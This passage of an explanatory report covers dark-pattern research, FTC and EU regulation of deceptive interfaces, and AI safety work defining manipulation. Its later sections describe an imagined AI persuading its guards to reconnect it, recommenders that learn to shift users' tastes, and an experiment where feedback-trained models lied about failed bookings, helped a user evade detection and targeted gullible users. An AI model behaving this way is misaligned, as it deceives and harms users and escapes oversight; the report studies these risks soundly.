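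All of these studies are much better at detecting a single bad decision than harm that accumulates. Di Geronimo and colleagues counted each dark pattern only the first time it appeared, so an app that prompted users for a rating once got the same score as one that did so every day. They left out grinding, because games tend to be generous in the first ten minutes, and forced continuity, because they would have had to subscribe to something and wait.

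Repetition could strengthen or weaken the effects of dark patterns. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues cite research by Shaw, who noticed that travel websites had used scarcity messages so heavily that consumers began to ignore them, even on other kinds of site. Repeated cookie notices may have strengthened the effect, since participants in the consent experiment complained that the constant requests wore them out, and some accepted just to make the window go away. Each acceptance takes almost no effort, but the sites that listed their partners named a median of 315 companies.

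Luguri and Strahilevitz's participants decided in minutes, and nobody had to pay for the plan. The woman who paid for a film service she didn't watch also decided quickly when she signed up, but most of her loss came from the monthly payments that followed. To measure such losses, researchers would have to follow real subscribers for months and compare them with customers of a service that was easy to leave.

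## Regulators act against deceptive interfaces, 2019–2026

No American law mentioned dark patterns when Mathur's team published its crawl of shopping websites in 2019. That April, US senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer had proposed banning large platforms from designing interfaces with the "purpose or substantial effect" of impairing users' choices. Congress never passed their bill, but California soon borrowed part of its wording. Most American cases have relied on older laws against deceptive and unfair business practices, while the European Union has been writing new laws.

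### Two old tests and a new definition

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices and has a separate test for each word. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if:

(a) it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances; and

(b) the misleading point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose.

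Congress wrote the test for unfairness into law in 1994. A practice is unfair if:

(a) it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;

(b) they cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves; and

(c) benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The film service's restarting timer is deceptive because its false deadline is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to her. The telephone line misleads nobody, so the FTC would have to call it unfair. A few months' fees can count as a substantial injury if many customers lose them, but the company would argue that anyone could have avoided the loss by calling. The link that reads "No, I don't care about films" is the hardest to challenge under either test, because it contains no false claim about the service and causes the customer no loss by itself.

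In September 2022 FTC staff published *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, following a public workshop with researchers and designers the year before. The report is guidance and created no new offence. It sorts dark patterns into four groups: designs that induce false beliefs, hide or delay important information, lead to unauthorised charges, or obscure and subvert privacy choices. The staff drew on research including the crawl by Mathur's team and Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments. They also advised companies that test their designs to check whether customers understand the terms, as well as how many buy. A company that did this would notice when a confusing page was winning its A/B tests, the danger Brignull had described in 2010.

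In November 2020, California's voters approved a privacy law that defines a dark pattern as an interface designed or manipulated "with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The senators' bill had covered interfaces with either that purpose or that effect, but California's definition includes only the effect. Under the state's 2023 regulations, a company's intent is a factor but is not decisive. An interface may also count as a dark pattern if the company knows its effect on users and leaves it in place. For example, a cancellation link that broke by accident could become a dark pattern if the company left it broken after months of complaints.

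The definition applies narrowly, however. Under the privacy law, a person's consent to the use of their personal data is invalid if a company obtains it through a dark pattern, but the law does not regulate how easily they can cancel a subscription.

### Fortnite's purchase button

In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds to settle FTC charges about unwanted purchases. It agreed to pay another $275 million in a separate case about children's privacy. *Fortnite* is free to play, and Epic earns money by selling costumes and dance moves for a virtual currency that players buy with real money.

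According to the FTC's complaint, players could buy an item by pressing a single button, and Epic assigned buttons inconsistently across screens. Players bought things by accident while waking the game from sleep mode, waiting for it to load, or trying to press the preview button, which was next to the buy button. For a time, children could also buy the game's currency with a parent's saved card without the parent doing anything. When customers disputed charges with their card companies, Epic locked their accounts.

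The FTC had evidence of what the designers were thinking, which Gray and colleagues had to guess when they classified screenshots. Its filing against Epic cites more than a million user complaints and repeated warnings from employees. One designer said he had put the refund request link in the settings menu to obscure it, and that no player had found it in the latest round of testing. When he asked whether to make it easier to find, a superior told him it was perfect where it was.

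The FTC treated the charges as unfair because people had lost money on purchases they had not authorised. It did not need to show that the buttons contained false information. Unfairness is therefore a more useful test than deception for obstruction and confusing layouts, provided somebody has lost money or is likely to.

### Amazon's "Iliad"

The case against Amazon concerned how customers joined and left Prime, its subscription for free delivery and other benefits. According to Fortune (2025), the FTC alleged that Amazon made it harder to buy things without Prime, and that some checkout buttons did not make clear that they also enrolled the customer. To leave, members had to go through a process that employees called "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in that process, while joining took one or two clicks.

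Much of the evidence against Amazon came from inside the company. Fortune reports that employees had called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer" and described the business of driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world". The law firm Willkie (2025) notes that internal documents often referred to "accidental" signups and that, according to the FTC, "Nonconsensual Enrollment" was a well-known practice at Amazon. Amazon argued that its designs met or exceeded industry standards and that most customers found them clear. Meeting industry standards is a weak defense if the whole industry uses the same tricks, and millions of customers could have been confused even if most were not.

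Business Insider reported in 2022, from internal documents, that cancellations had fallen by 14% at one point in 2017 after Amazon introduced Iliad. Iliad seems to have reduced cancellations, but the figure doesn't show how. Some members may have given up, while others may have read about a benefit they had forgotten and decided to stay, which Amazon could fairly call persuasion. Telling the two groups apart would require asking the people who stayed or checking whether they went on to use Prime. Amazon could have offered a simpler process, since it agreed with the European Commission in July 2022 to let European members cancel in two clicks.

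The FTC's main legal tool was the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) describes what the act requires of companies that treat a customer's silence as consent to further charges. They must disclose the important terms before taking billing details, obtain express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. To win a civil penalty, the FTC must also show that the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the law, so the remarks about a "shady world" were useful evidence.

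The FTC had sued Amazon in June 2023, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025). In September 2025, shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the 2010 law by collecting billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. Amazon settled two days after opening arguments. Neither the company nor the two executives the FTC had also sued admitted guilt. The case began under a Democratic FTC chair and ended under a Republican one. The commissioners approved the settlement unanimously, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025).

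Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds (Ho, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*; Willkie). Willkie describes the penalty as the FTC's largest ever for a rule violation. About 35 million people were eligible for refunds, or roughly $43 each. According to Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members*, people who had joined through certain offers and then used few of Prime's benefits would automatically receive $51, and others could claim if they had tried to cancel and failed. Prime cost $14.99 a month, so $51 covers less than four months of an unwanted membership. Inside Retail reports that Amazon makes $2.5 billion in sales every 33 hours.

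The settlement also requires Amazon to give customers a clear button for declining Prime. Amazon may no longer label it "No, I don't want Free Shipping", a mild case of confirmshaming. But because the case ended before a verdict, no court decided whether a process like Iliad is a "simple" way to cancel.

### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC had tried to settle that question with a rule. Its 1973 Negative Option Rule covered only plans like those of the old book clubs, which sent members a notice and then shipped the goods unless they declined. In October 2024, after more than 16,000 public comments, the commissioners voted 3–2 to replace it with the click-to-cancel rule, which covered every kind of automatic renewal and required companies to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. The film service would have had to let people cancel online if they had joined online.

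Rijo reports that the FTC justified the rule partly by the number of complaints about such subscriptions, which rose from 42 a day in 2021 to nearly 70 a day in 2024. Complaints are weak evidence of how common a practice is, because they also rise when more people subscribe or learn where to complain. But they show that people noticed they had lost money, which a web crawl or an experiment with an imaginary product can't show.

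On 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply with the rule, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck it down because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires for rules that will affect the economy by more than $100 million. The judges did not say that the FTC lacked the power to make such a rule. Their decision restored the 1973 version, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains.

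The FTC started again in March 2026 with an advance notice, the earliest formal step in making a rule. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the FTC included no draft text and asked whether a new rule is necessary. Comments were due by 13 April. Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) explains that after reviewing them, the commissioners could propose a rule or take no further action. The United States therefore still has no national requirement that cancelling a subscription be as easy as signing up. Bode's *click to cancel* (2026) reports that New York City announced its own click-to-cancel rules in July 2026.

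The FTC can still bring cases one at a time. In January 2026 it accused the question-and-answer site JustAnswer of advertising access for $1 to $5 and then charging up to $125 a month. The monthly fee allegedly appeared in small type between the boxes for card details and the confirmation button.

Card companies require some businesses to send reminders even where no law does. Since April 2020, Visa has required businesses that offer free trials to send customers a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge. The DVD rental company that Brignull placed in the middle of his continuum sent no reminders, and would now be breaking its contract with Visa.

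### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. According to the Act's preamble, the ban covers designs that do this "either on purpose or in effect".

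The ban is much narrower than it sounds. As EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, it applies only to online platforms and excludes any practice already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which deals with how businesses sell to consumers, or by the GDPR, which deals with personal data.

A platform that hides the cancel button for its paid version is selling something, so the directive applies. If it ticks the consent boxes in a cookie notice in advance, the GDPR applies. Article 25 does not cover the film service at all, because the Act defines a "platform" as a service that publishes material from its users, such as a social network or an online marketplace. That leaves Article 25 mostly with designs that affect people as users of a platform rather than as customers or sources of data. In December 2025 the Commission fined the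 social network X €120 million under the Act, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that had once marked verified accounts.

The 2005 directive covers most commercial dark patterns, but only in general terms, so an authority usually has to argue that a particular design would lead the average consumer to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. The law firm Goodwin (2025) says that EU laws also describe dark patterns in different words, such as "coerce", "deceive", "manipulate" and "subvert", which causes confusion and could lead several authorities to pursue the same conduct. Philosophers disagree about whether an open guilt trip is manipulation, so it may be unclear to a company which of these words covers a guilt-inducing link.

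### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to close the gaps. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, still have to agree on a text. The act would apply 12 months after entering into force.

The Act would replace the 2005 directive, which national parliaments had to turn into their own laws, with a regulation, which applies directly. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says that a regulation would replace 27 national versions, and that EU-level enforcement in specific cases is legally impossible without one. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) notes that the Commission can currently coordinate national authorities but cannot enforce consumer law itself. Under a companion proposal,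 the Commission could investigate large cross-border infringements and fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. In coordinated cases, national authorities would have to be able to impose fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

Article 10 would ban interfaces that traders design, organise or operate "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Its wording resembles that of Article 25, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, including the film service.

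A blacklist in an annex would ban certain designs in all circumstances, so nobody would have to argue about their effect on the average consumer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, cites a count of ten banned designs, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras, nagging pop-ups, fake notifications and needlessly complicated ways of refusing an offer.

The Commission could add to the list by "delegated act", without a new law. A general ban with an expandable list suits Gray and colleagues' finding that the broad strategies stay largely the same while new low-level tricks keep appearing. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power and want to extend it to the older, mostly offline part of the blacklist. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, there will probably be a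 dispute over whether the Commission may add outright bans this way, because EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature.

**Addictive design.** Services would have to let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use. Article 17 mentions autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily visits, and certain interactions with AI. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the EU KIDS Act, a proposed law on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

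The duty covers features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use and features it could reasonably foresee would do so. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander proposed almost the same standard for persuasive technology in 1999. The duty would apply to a company whose automated tests selected an addictive feature that nobody had planned. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so an authority would not have to show that anyone bought anything.

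A free trial could become a paid subscription only if the customer actively agreed at the end of the trial. Companies would have to send reminders before renewals and let customers cancel online in a few clicks.

### Criticism of the proposal

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, welcomes the blacklist. But she objects that the off switch in Article 17 leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies test and profit from. The Commission had considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its public consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to let consumers opt in.

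That percentage is weak evidence of what the public thinks, because people who answer such consultations are not a representative sample. The research on cookie notices supports her side better, because few people changed boxes that were already ticked. If people treat autoplay the same way, most will leave it on whether or not they want it. But cookie notices interrupt people who want to do something else, while someone annoyed by autoplay has a reason to look for the switch.

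Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (roughly, "five reasons why the Digital Fairness Act is a wimpy law"), also fears that the controls could become as tiresome as cookie banners. Domínguez de Olazábal warns that some addictive features might already be unlawful as manipulation, and that a company could cite its off switch as a defence. She wants the text to rule out that defence.

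Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, is more favourable. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), he calls the proposal the biggest reform of consumer law in 20 years and thinks it fits well with existing legislation. But he points out that the rule on trials covers only free ones, so a company could avoid it by charging a euro. This is a serious gap, since the rule would not cover the Boston Globe's 99-cent offer or the one-dollar offers that the FTC attributes to JustAnswer.

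Critics and scholars disagree about the proposal's definition of vulnerable consumers, which covers people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or credulity, or because of a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair their judgement. Sibony and colleagues approve of the definition because it includes vulnerability that comes from a person's situation as well as from the group she belongs to. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the threshold is too high. Tiredness, money worries or loneliness can change how someone responds to pressure, and a company that tracks her behaviour may notice before she does. Most people are sometimes lonely or tired without losing their judgement, so the definition seems to leave out the moments when a well-timed message would work best.

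The rules on personalisation are limited in a similar way. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiles of people the company knows are minors, or on sensitive data such as health. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment would also have banned personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities more generally, but the proposal leaves this out. Article 12 would therefore not stop a shop like Kaptein's from learning that an adult customer gives in to scarcity messages and sending her more of them. To stop this, an authority would have to argue under Article 10 that the shop was manipulating her.

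The Commission says that the proposals could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion or more. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that the Commission's figure includes the value of people's time, such as the minutes they spend looking for a cancel button. This is why it can exceed the financial harm, but it also makes the estimate depend heavily on how much an hour of people's time is worth.

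### What regulators have to prove

None of these laws requires a regulator to prove that a company meant to trick people or that a particular customer lost money. The laws differ in how much a regulator must show about a design's effect.

| Law | What the regulator must show | Role of intent | Is a likely effect enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC deception test | The design misleads reasonable consumers about something material | None | Yes |
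| FTC unfairness test | It causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and benefits do not outweigh | None | Yes |
| ROSCA (2010) | The company failed in one of its three duties | Civil penalties require knowledge | No effect to prove |
| California's privacy law | The interface substantially impairs choice | One factor among others | No, it must have the effect |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | A platform's interface deceives, manipulates or materially impairs free decisions | None | Unclear, since the article does not say "likely" |
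| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | The interface deceives, manipulates or materially distorts economic behaviour | None in the general ban | Yes |
| Digital Fairness Act, blacklist (proposed) | The company used a listed design | Depends on the listed design | No effect to prove |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | A feature encourages compulsive use and users cannot switch it off | Either intent or foreseeability | Yes, if the company could reasonably foresee it |

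Academic research has mostly helped show that there was a problem worth regulating. FTC staff used it this way in 2022. In Europe, the Commission's study of popular websites and apps informed the 2024 review of consumer law that led to the Digital Fairness Act. In individual cases, internal documents and test results have mattered more, because a regulator has to show what a particular company's design did to its customers. Luguri and Strahilevitz's percentages, for example, come from an experiment with a fictitious data protection plan, so they cannot measure how many people joined Prime by accident.

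Research could also help regulators choose which techniques to target. Obstruction was among the most effective techniques in Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, and both the click-to-cancel rule and the proposed blacklist address it. The blacklist also includes false claims of low stock, although urgent messages did not increase sales in that experiment. Banning such claims is still easy to defend, because only the seller benefits from them.

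A ban on false low-stock messages will be hard to enforce because, as Mathur's team found, outsiders can seldom show that such a message is false. An authority that can demand documents can compare the message with the shop's stock records. If the shop also shows different customers different messages, investigators will need a record of what each customer saw.

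## How AI safety research defined manipulation, 2014–2026

AI safety researchers worried about influence that nobody had planned, unlike the screens in the Epic and Amazon cases, which designers had built and managers had approved. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system far more capable than people. Such a system could reach almost any goal more easily if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off, and influencing people is one way to achieve both. Bostrom therefore listed social manipulation among the abilities that could help the system gain power. For example, if its makers had cut it off from the internet, it might persuade its human guards to connect it.

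Bostrom's imaginary manipulator resembles a human one because it has a goal, understands people and makes plans. Later researchers noticed that much simpler systems might also end up influencing people without understanding them.

### Recommenders that gain by changing tastes

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or articles a website shows each user. Some use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. The reward is a number that developers choose to stand for success, such as the minutes a user spends watching.

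Suppose a recommender shows a woman two videos. It can choose two that suit her current tastes, or start with one she likes a little less but that makes her want more like it.

| Strategy | First video | Second video | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve her present tastes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Change her tastes | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |

A system that maximises the total will choose the second strategy, although nobody designed it to manipulate her. It only has to learn by trial and error that this sequence produces a higher total, which requires no concept of "taste".

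The result depends on how far ahead the system optimizes. A system that optimizes only for the next video chooses 5 minutes over 4 and leaves her tastes unchanged. If a system counts each minute of the second video as a fraction γ of a minute of the first, it compares 5 + 5γ with 4 + 8γ and changes her tastes whenever γ is greater than one third.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed that the simple protection of making a system short-sighted can fail. They call an incentive "hidden" if the system behaves as though it did not exist, and warn that a change in the training method can lead the system to act on it. In one of their tests, a program guesses two random numbers that average zero, and its penalty is the sum of the squared errors. In any single round, the best guess is zero for both. But if the program guesses more than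 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round. Guessing this way every round adds about 0.25 to the penalty each time but removes the part caused by the other number's variance, so it lowers the total penalty if that variance is large enough.

An ordinary learning algorithm did not learn the trick. Krueger and colleagues then trained several copies at once and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. The programs now often learned the trick, even though the scoring had not changed and each program was still short-sighted, because the selection favored programs whose earlier guesses had made later rounds easier. In a simulated news recommender, the same training method changed users' interests sooner, faster and further than ordinary training did. Moving the programs between environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence,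 solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

A company runs a similar selection process when it tries several short-sighted recommenders and keeps whichever gets the most viewing after a month. It would keep the version that happened to get 12 minutes. Brignull had warned in 2010 that careless A/B testing could produce dark patterns in much the same way.

Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh called the problem "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). In their simulation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because polarised users responded more reliably to later ones. Both this study and Krueger's used simulated users whose interests the recommender could change. They show that algorithms will take advantage of this, but not how easily real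 people's tastes change.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and three colleagues tried to measure and discourage the changes that recommenders cause in users' preferences. They compared an ordinary recommender with one penalised for shifting simulated users' preferences in undesirable ways, and scored the recommendations by three standards.

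| Preferences used for scoring | Ordinary recommender | Penalised recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had after its influence | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender scores higher only when judged by the preferences it helped create. A company that measures engagement sees only that score, and the penalty would lower it by about 30%.

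People's original preferences may not be the right standard either. Someone who learns to enjoy opera probably does not want protection from that change. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. They usually prefer removing the incentive, because people also change in response to good arguments and evidence.

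### A definition for language models

A recommender can only choose what to show people, whereas a chatbot can argue with them, flatter them or make them feel guilty. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a definition of manipulation for systems that communicate in language. A system's communication is manipulative if:

(a) a person registers something from the system;

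(b) the person responds in a way that benefits the system; and

(c) the response results from bypassed rational deliberation, a faulty mental state, or pressure, where the system penalizes the person for not doing what it says.

The three causes in (c) come from competing philosophical accounts of manipulation, and any one cause is enough, so the definition can include an open guilt trip like Mike's, which the hidden-influence account leaves out. Kenton and colleagues' examples include charming people, making them doubt their own judgement, and threatening to stop talking to them.

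Kenton and colleagues require that manipulation benefit the system, to distinguish it from error. The benefit can simply be a higher reward in training, and the system need not enjoy it. A chatbot may mislead people at random for many reasons, but if misleading them raises its reward, training will tend to make it do so systematically. Developers can try to prevent this by changing what they reward. Kenton and colleagues do not require intent, because it is hard to establish in an AI system.

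They treat deception in a similar way, adapting a definition from research on animal signals. A signal is deceptive if it is false and the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would make sense if the signal were true. This includes even white lies, and because people expect an AI assistant to cooperate with them, the adapted definition also covers withholding information, which biologists usually leave out.

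Kenton and colleagues use a very broad definition of manipulation. It can cover a story that plays on the reader's emotions, or graphic pictures that discourage smoking. They accept this because they would rather know about such influence and then decide whether it is harmful. That is reasonable for a developer testing a model, but the definition would be too broad for a regulator because it would cover many novels.

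The benefit condition is also narrower than it looks. Suppose a companion chatbot says "You're leaving already?" because developers rewarded long conversations in training, and the user stays out of guilt. This counts as manipulation. If the model instead learned the phrase from stories, and no part of its training rewarded keeping people in a conversation, the user's staying does not benefit the model in this sense. The definition then does not apply, even though the user reads the same words and feels the same guilt.

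### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by considering the whole training setup, including the text a model learns to imitate. It describes four criteria a definition might use and the difficulties with each, but does not offer a single definition.

| Criterion | What it asks | A possible test | Main difficulty |
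|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Would influencing the person raise the system's reward in training? | Trace how its actions can affect its reward | A system may never act on an incentive, or may manipulate without one |
| Intent | Does it act as if it were planning how the influence serves an objective? | Change the effects of its actions and see whether it adapts | Researchers do not agree on a test |
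| Covertness | Is the person unaware of how it is trying to influence her? | Ask her, or test whether she can predict what it will do | A question may suggest its own answer |
| Harm | Is she worse off than she would otherwise have been? | Estimate how she would have changed without the system | Someone has to choose the comparison |

Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows how a system's actions affect its reward. In the two-step example, one arrow runs from the first video to the woman's tastes, and another from her tastes to the minutes she watches later. Because this path runs through her tastes, the recommender has an incentive to change them. Such diagrams are much harder to draw for a language model, and Carroll and colleagues knew of no one who had tried.

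Measuring harm requires an account of how people would have changed without the system. For a social network, the comparison could be with posts shown at random, posts shown in order of date, a competitor, or no network at all. These baselines can give different answers. If people would have become more politically extreme without the recommender, a system that kept their views "natural" would have to let that happen. Defining all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid the problem, but it would also make a program that teaches children mathematics manipulative.

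Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she does not. This argument has the same weakness as Susser and colleagues' verdict on Janice, since few people would say that a chatbot coerced a user who resented its guilt trip but stayed for another ten minutes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies several of the same criteria to European law, more cautiously treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

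### Objections to attributing intent to a model

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They do not claim that such a system is conscious or has the moral status of a person. They consider intent because leaving it out can make a definition too broad. For example, a system that tries random actions during training may produce a harmful, covert message only once, by accident, and it would be odd to call that manipulation.

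The strictest tests of intent depend on whether the system expected an action to serve its objective better than the alternatives. Researchers cannot simply read a language model's expectations or objectives from the billions of numbers that make it up, although they are developing methods for studying its internal workings.

A second objection is that the planning may not take place in the model. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, no individual program looked ahead, but the selection process favoured programs that influenced the future. Someone who examined only the winning program would find manipulative behaviour but no plan behind it. The same could be true of a chatbot whose developer tested many versions and kept the one that produced the longest conversations.

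Attributing intent to a model might also give its developer an excuse. Carroll and colleagues explicitly reject that excuse and hold designers responsible for safety even when a system behaves unpredictably. For most practical purposes, it seems better to ask whether a model repeats a manipulative technique across many conversations. Outsiders can check this, and it separates accidents from systematic behaviour, which is the main reason for wanting a concept of intent.

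### Process harm and six mechanisms

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, avoid the question of intent by defining manipulative outputs. An output is manipulative if:

(a) it is likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences;

(b) it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information; and

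(c) it is likely to subvert or degrade their decision-making.

Daniel Susser, who had defined manipulation as hidden influence in 2019, is one of the authors, but the new definition does not require the influence to be hidden. It applies to what the model writes, so a researcher can apply it to a transcript without knowing how the developer trained the model. Judging what is "likely" to degrade someone's decision-making is still difficult.

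The paper's distinction between process harm and outcome harm, which Akbulut and colleagues later used in their experiments, also applies to honest persuasion. A chatbot might give someone accurate reasons to eat more healthily, which is a harmless process, and the person might go on to develop an eating disorder, which is a harmful outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm partly because outcomes vary widely between people. Advice to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight.

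They then describe six mechanisms through which a model can persuade people, and rank them by the risk of process harm.

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Claiming false expertise, posing as a human | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Guilt, fearmongering, threats | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I", simulating feelings | Intermediate |
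| Trust and rapport | Flattery, agreement, claims of a relationship | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, decoys, selective facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to her views | Lower |

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the ranking is "not an exact science". The low rating for personalisation is the most questionable. They argue that adapting a message doesn't necessarily weaken people's judgement, since a chatbot can tell a traveller in a hurry that the train is fast and an environmentalist that it is clean. This is fair, but they also note that personalisation makes other techniques more effective, such as frightening someone prone to anxiety. Kaptein's adaptive shop only personalised, and it learned which kind of pressure worked on each customer.

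The paper suggests several remedies, including programs that detect manipulative language and training that penalises it. Jigsaw, a Google unit, had already built detectors for fearmongering and scapegoating. Training on human ratings is less promising, because people may not notice manipulation or may rate it highly.

### Training a model on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers reward a model for pleasing its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer, Meta, had already trained to be safe. The same model also played the users, although in one setting GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, gave the users' ratings. The conversations began from about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

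- In "therapy talk", users described problems such as gambling or violent urges and often wanted encouragement.
- In "booking assistance", users asked for a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool always failed, and they could not see the error.
- In "action advice", users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying cigarettes.
- In "political questions", users revealed their opinions in the way they asked.

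After each round of conversations, the simulated users rated each one from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues trained the model to imitate its replies in the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid those in the lowest-rated sixteenth, then repeated the process with the new version.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in every setting. The booking assistant told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and the adviser left out the drawbacks of harmful choices. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked whether she could sell medicine from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called this "a temporary loan" and told her how to avoid detection. The researchers also found large increases in harmful behaviour in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model.

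Few real users would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mix of simulated users. Most now gave harmful replies low ratings. The rest were "gameable", meaning the model could earn high ratings from them by harmful means. Their profiles suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

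In another version, half the users were gameable, and their profiles differed from the others' only in favourite colour. The model learned to treat people who liked red differently from people who liked blue, without being told which users were gullible. When the opening situations were identical and the model could identify gameable users only through conversation, 75% of its conversations with them were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

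Such targeting is hard to detect. If a model harms only 2% of its users, an auditor who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. In the 2% condition, the manipulative model also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tested two remedies, with disappointing results. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The model scored better on the standard tests, however, which might have reassured its developer. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but the booking assistant switched to a subtler way of pleasing users. It stopped lying about failed bookings and started suggesting that users might not want to travel, for instance because of the weather.

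Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes described deceiving people for their own benefit. The researchers do not treat this apparent evidence of intent as conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer.

The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can produce manipulation without anyone planning it. It cannot show how often this happens with real people, because the researchers deliberately made the simulated users easy to exploit and, in the advice setting, arranged for harmful choices to turn out well.

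The results also differ from what the recommender studies predicted. In the two-step example, the system accepts a lower reward now to get more later. Most of Williams and colleagues' conversations had only one or two turns, and when they tried longer ones, of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase much. Their models mainly exploited weaknesses that users already had, so the researchers call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper changes to what people want. A short-sighted system is therefore safer in one respect, but it can still learn to flatter people because flattery brings an immediate reward.

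### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

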